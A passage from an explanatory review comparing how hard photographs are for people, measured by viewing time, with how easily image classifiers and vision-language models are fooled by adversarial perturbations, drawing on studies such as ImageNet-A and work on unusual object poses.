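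This is good evidence that images on which AlexNet fails need more processing in the brain. It is weaker evidence about images that people find hard, because Kar and colleagues chose challenge images that monkeys recognised well. People took only 25 milliseconds longer to respond to them than to the control images. In the viewing-time experiment, by contrast, most viewers could not name the hardest photographs after a quarter of a second. Kar and colleagues also did not attack any images.

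More layers can partly make up for the lack of recurrence. Networks with more than 20 layers failed on fewer of the images than AlexNet, which has eight, and the images they still got wrong took the monkeys' brains even longer to resolve. Wichmann and Geirhos explain that a recurrent network that runs for a limited number of steps is equivalent to a feedforward network with extra layers for each step. Recurrence saves space and energy but adds no ability in principle, so the explanation depends on the amount of processing, not on recurrence itself.

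Maniquet and colleagues' results agree with this. A mask significantly lowered people's accuracy on the eight harder conditions but not on the nine easier ones, which suggests that people needed extra processing for the harder ones. But once the researchers allowed for network size, recurrent networks were no more accurate than feedforward ones. The recurrence in these networks may not resemble the brain's closely enough to help. *Beyond core object recognition* notes that recognising partly hidden objects, a common test case for recurrence, is thought to take more than feedforward processing. Missing information and processing time may therefore be parts of the same explanation.

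Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, tested whether people perform like networks when they lack the extra time. They rendered 51 objects upright and in unusual poses, making 147 images, and asked 24 people to choose between two names for each image they saw. A mask followed the two short exposures. The last three rows of the table are for vision-language models, which accept both images and text.

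| Viewer | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

When people saw each image for 40 milliseconds, they were about as accurate on unusual poses as the five classifiers, but they made different mistakes. The classifiers scored 80.0% on poses that another network, EfficientNet, had labelled correctly and 54.2% on poses it had mislabelled. People's accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups. All five classifiers mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, but most people did not. Most people misidentified a jellyfish that resembled a lampshade at 40 milliseconds, while all the classifiers got it right.

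Ollikka and colleagues chose nearly half of the unusual poses because EfficientNet had failed on them, which puts networks at a disadvantage. But even on the other poses, the best of the five classifiers scored only 82%, while people with unlimited time were almost perfect. The experiment shows that people need time to cope with unusual poses, and that people without that time don't simply behave like feedforward networks.

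Ollikka and colleagues did not try any attacks either, so the prediction about perturbations remains untested. Researchers could test it with networks that can either stop early or continue processing. *SATBench* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2022) compared four such networks with 148 people who had to respond at a beep, between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds after the image appeared. People were more accurate when they had more time. Researchers could measure the minimal perturbation at each of a network's stopping points and check whether further processing protects slowly recognised photographs more than others.

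### The case against a shared failure

Any of these explanations could be correct even if people and networks fail in different ways. Wichmann and Geirhos argue that adversarial examples are neither hard nor ambiguous images, and point out that an attacker can start from any image, including a clear one. They made a ResNet-50 label a clear photograph of bananas as a baseball, a power drill and a crocodile, using perturbations with an L-infinity limit of 0.01.

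Wichmann and Geirhos's "crocodile conjecture" is that no perturbation within that limit would make a person call the bananas a crocodile if they had at least 100 to 200 milliseconds to look. Elsayed and colleagues did mislead some people with perturbed photographs, but Wichmann and Geirhos regard that experiment as an edge case. People had to choose between two similar options, such as dogs and cats, and were right only about 75% of the time.

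This argument is convincing against the idea that vulnerability to attack is just a machine's version of human difficulty, but it doesn't contradict the link, which concerns how large a change each image needs. An attacker may be able to fool a network on almost any photograph at an ε of 0.01, yet need only a tenth of that for some. At an ε of 0.01, few of the photographs that Pestana and colleagues attacked kept their correct label on all three networks, so differences between the rest can only show up at smaller values of ε or on single networks.

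Undefended networks also fail on photographs that people recognise at once, after changes that people do not notice. This is another objection to the idea that networks fail for the same reasons as people. If they did, such changes should not alter their answers on the easiest photographs.

The best reply uses the estimate d ≈ m/‖g‖. Suppose that an easy photograph has a margin of 6, a hard one has a margin of 1.5, and both have a gradient norm of 300 (invented figures). The estimated distances are 0.02 and 0.005. Both are much too small for a person to notice, but the hard photograph still needs only a quarter as much change. The steep gradient makes both photographs fragile, and its causes may have nothing to do with people, while the difference in margin may reflect something that people also find hard. This reply keeps the link but limits its importance, because human difficulty would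 then explain none of the fragility that the two photographs share.

The same property of an image may also affect people and networks through different mechanisms. For example, dim light might slow people down because their eyes need longer to gather enough signal, and reduce a network's margin because its training set contains few dark photographs. Human difficulty and ease of attack would then be correlated even though people and the network processed the photographs in quite different ways.

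Evidence about mistakes suggests that the mechanisms do differ. Researchers measure this with error consistency, which compares how often two observers are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance. If the observers are right on shares p and q of the images and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree in this sense on a share c = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). The score is then

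error consistency = (observed agreement − c) / (1 − c)

Error consistency measures how far two observers get the same images right and wrong, with 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. In an experiment with 52 networks and 90 people that Wichmann and Geirhos review, the best networks were only about half as consistent with people as people were with one another. Networks also rely on different features. When an image combined the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant, people nearly always classified it by shape. Networks trained on ImageNet classified such images by texture in 57% to 83% of cases, depending on their design.

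Half the human level is still above chance, however, so the mechanisms may partly overlap. Wichmann and Geirhos add that newer networks make more human-like mistakes and rely more on shape. Viewing times could help predict which photographs are easy to attack even if human difficulty and adversarial vulnerability share only a cause, not a mechanism. Evidence for a shared mechanism would have to come from altering the features people use to recognise an object. If this changed both viewing time and the minimal perturbation much more than equally large changes to other features did, people and the network would probably be using the same features.

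### "Natural adversarial examples"

The phrase "natural adversarial examples" can lead readers to confuse hard images with attacked ones. It refers to the photographs in ImageNet-A, 7,500 unaltered pictures from 200 ImageNet classes. According to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021), the dataset's makers ran a ResNet-50 on photographs that people had uploaded with tags, and discarded those it labelled correctly or mislabelled with low confidence. Wichmann and Geirhos call the dataset great but object to the name, because "these hard images have nothing to do with adversarial examples".

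ImageNet-A can't show that hard images are easy to attack. ResNet-50 mislabels every photograph in it before any attack, so there is no correct label for an attack to change. The dataset also includes only confident mistakes, so many of the photographs may be well inside the wrong class's region rather than close to the decision boundary.

The makers also selected photographs that were hard for a network, whether or not people found them hard. Li and colleagues traced many of the failures to backgrounds that were large, cluttered or unusual, such as the shore around a stranded stingray. When volunteers cropped the photographs around the object, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 0% to 25%. About two thirds of the gain came from removing the background and the rest from enlarging the object.

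Li and colleagues then tested people on ImageNet-A-Plus, a version of ImageNet-A with less background. They trained four adults on sample photographs from the 200 classes and kept the two who correctly labelled at least 90% of a set of ordinary ImageNet photographs. These two annotators labelled 600 ImageNet-A-Plus photographs, with accuracies of 79.5% and 76.7%. Both were right on 384 photographs, only one was right on 169, and both were wrong on 47. Networks also tended to do worse on the photographs that the annotators missed.

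The trend fits the fall in clean accuracy at longer viewing times, but the evidence is weak. Li and colleagues show it only in a chart, and a network's accuracy on 47 photographs can have a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points. Two annotators are also too few to measure difficulty well. They did tend to miss the same photographs, since unrelated mistakes would have overlapped on only about 29. But their error consistency works out at only 0.18, so one annotator got many of the photographs right that the other missed.

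Wrong labels could also produce part of the trend. Li and colleagues removed some obvious errors, including a photograph labelled "ambulance" that showed no ambulance. Any errors that remained would count as failures for both people and networks. The test involved no attack, so it measured only ordinary mistakes.

### Limits of the evidence

The viewing-time result compares groups of photographs, and a clear difference between groups can still be a poor guide to a single photograph. Suppose that difficulty and ease of attack have a correlation of 0.30, as in the invented example, and that both follow a bell curve. Of two photographs picked at random, the one that is harder for people will also be easier to attack only about 60% of the time. That is enough to affect the results of a large test, but for one pair it is not much better than a coin toss.

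The ranking may also change with the attack and the network. The only direct comparisons with viewing times used FGSM on one ResNet-50, and Wichmann and Geirhos note that vision transformers have been replacing convolutional networks of this kind since 2020. They regard any comparison between networks and people as a snapshot. Carlini and colleagues found that their rankings stayed broadly the same across network designs, but they did not compare them with viewing times.

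Another limit is that Mayo and colleagues used tightly cropped photographs of household objects. The effect of cropping on ImageNet-A shows how much the background can matter to a network. In a whole scene, a network may respond to something behind the object that people easily ignore. Cropping removes this difference, so the link could be weaker in ordinary photographs.

There is very little evidence about vision-language models. Mayo and colleagues measured the clean accuracy of CLIP but did not attack it. Ollikka and colleagues tested 2024 models on unusual poses, and scores ranged from 45.8% for Claude 3 Opus, slightly below chance, to 97.7% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, so a result for one model may not hold for another. Newer models have since replaced them, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether photographs that people recognise slowly are easier to attack on such models.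 To test this, researchers would need a model whose gradients they can compute. They would also have to fix the question and the possible answers, because a model that replies in free text does not provide a list of class scores from which to calculate a margin.
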